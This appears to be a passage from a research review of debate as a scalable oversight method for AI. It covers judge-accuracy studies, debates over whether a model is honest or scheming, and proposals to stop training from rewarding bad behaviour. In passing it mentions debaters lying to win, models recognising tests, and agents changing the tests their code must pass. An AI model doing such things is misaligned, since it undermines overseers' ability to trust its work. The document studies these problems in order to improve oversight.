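Many of the encouraging results from 2023 and 2024 came from experiments in which the judge lacked information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of task with AI debaters. Across debates and single advisers, human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgements. In 67% of their mistakes after a debate, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that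 training debaters on such a task raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

A debater in these studies could win by quoting a passage that settled the question. A reviewer who already has the full research report can't gain much from such quotes. Earlier studies found weak or mixed effects from debate when the judge could read everything.

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, also hid information. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when debaters chose them. A recent rerun with better comparisons, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, found that debate stayed reliable as the debaters became more capable, while a single adviser increasingly misled the judge. But debate barely beat combining the judge's guesses from many random views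 of the image.

Human judges may also have had a knowledge advantage over the models that won't last. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't.

### Debating whether a model is honest

Research claims are harder to break into checkable steps than mathematics problems. Suppose experimenters give a model 1,000 tasks it can't complete, and it admits failure on 980 of them. Alice writes, "This experiment shows that the model is honest." Bob can attack anything her claim depends on.

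| What the claim depends on | Could a judge settle it during a debate? |
|---|---|
| The model admitted failure 980 times | Yes, by counting |
| The experimenters classified ambiguous replies correctly | Mostly, by reading the replies that Bob objects to |
| The model didn't recognise the test | Partly, but it might take another experiment |
| A model that admits failure here will also admit it in ordinary use | No, because experts could reasonably disagree |
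| The result says much about whether the model is scheming | No, for the same reason |

If Bob attacks the count, the judge can decide in a minute. But he may do better to attack the last two points, where he has a chance of winning whether or not Alice is right. The debate would then end on the questions the judge needed help with. In the mathematics experiment, Bob had already learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems.

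Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be common, because some parts of a fuzzy question will be fuzzy too. They think splitting up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. It seems true of the example, where "Does honesty about failed tasks carry over to ordinary use?" is a clearer question than "Is the model honest?"

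The parts also combine differently from the steps of a proof. One false step invalidates a proof, so debaters can settle the matter by following a single line of argument. A safety assessment might rest on twenty experiments. If Bob shows that one was faulty, he may win the debate, even though the judge should become only slightly less confident in the assessment. And if all twenty share a doubtful assumption, Alice could defend each one successfully even though the assessment is far too confident.

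Prover-estimator debate deals with part of this problem. Bob gives probabilities for combinations of claims, so he can say that several experiments would probably fail together. But the method needs a fixed rule for what follows from each combination. For the ten ranges of factors, the rule is that all ten claims must be true. Nobody has such a rule for turning twenty experiments into a probability of scheming. The method also relies on the final human judgement being correct, which it may not be when the task is hard to supervise.

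### Replies and current work

Bob could attack the shared assumption. If he says that all twenty experiments rely on the same theory, which a tired reviewer might miss, a judge can check the claim by reading them. Debate would therefore be useful for finding dependencies, but people would still have to decide how much each one matters.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes another version, in which the judge can consider the whole exchange instead of focusing on a single point, and practises on questions with known answers. This should make a verdict less dependent on one detail, but according to the update, some questions would take an extremely large amount of resources to settle and others might be impossible.

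*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for ways to partly protect debate from mistakes that human judges share. One possibility is to use several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the confident judges make.

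In a post about their experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a more modest use of debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, even by lying. Developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's ability to write a first answer, so his honesty matters only if his lies make her answers worse. People would write the rules and audit the results instead of judging each debate. The main aim would be to stop everyday training from rewarding bad behaviour, such as changing the tests an agent's code is supposed to pass.

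This is a good answer to the complaint that Bob argues unfairly, and the mathematics results support it. It helps less with a safety assessment, where people need to know whether one particular conclusion is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also acknowledge that the word limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw, and that debate works only if both systems are really trying to win.

They plan to study fuzzy tasks next, possibly using a stronger model's judgement in place of correct answers. That would show whether debate moves a weak judge's verdicts towards those of a stronger one, but the stronger model may have the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues would avoid this problem by comparing existing methods, such as debate, with newer ones on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. The evidence in these tasks would be correlated in complicated ways. They would also test whether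 AI agents can predict groups of related events.
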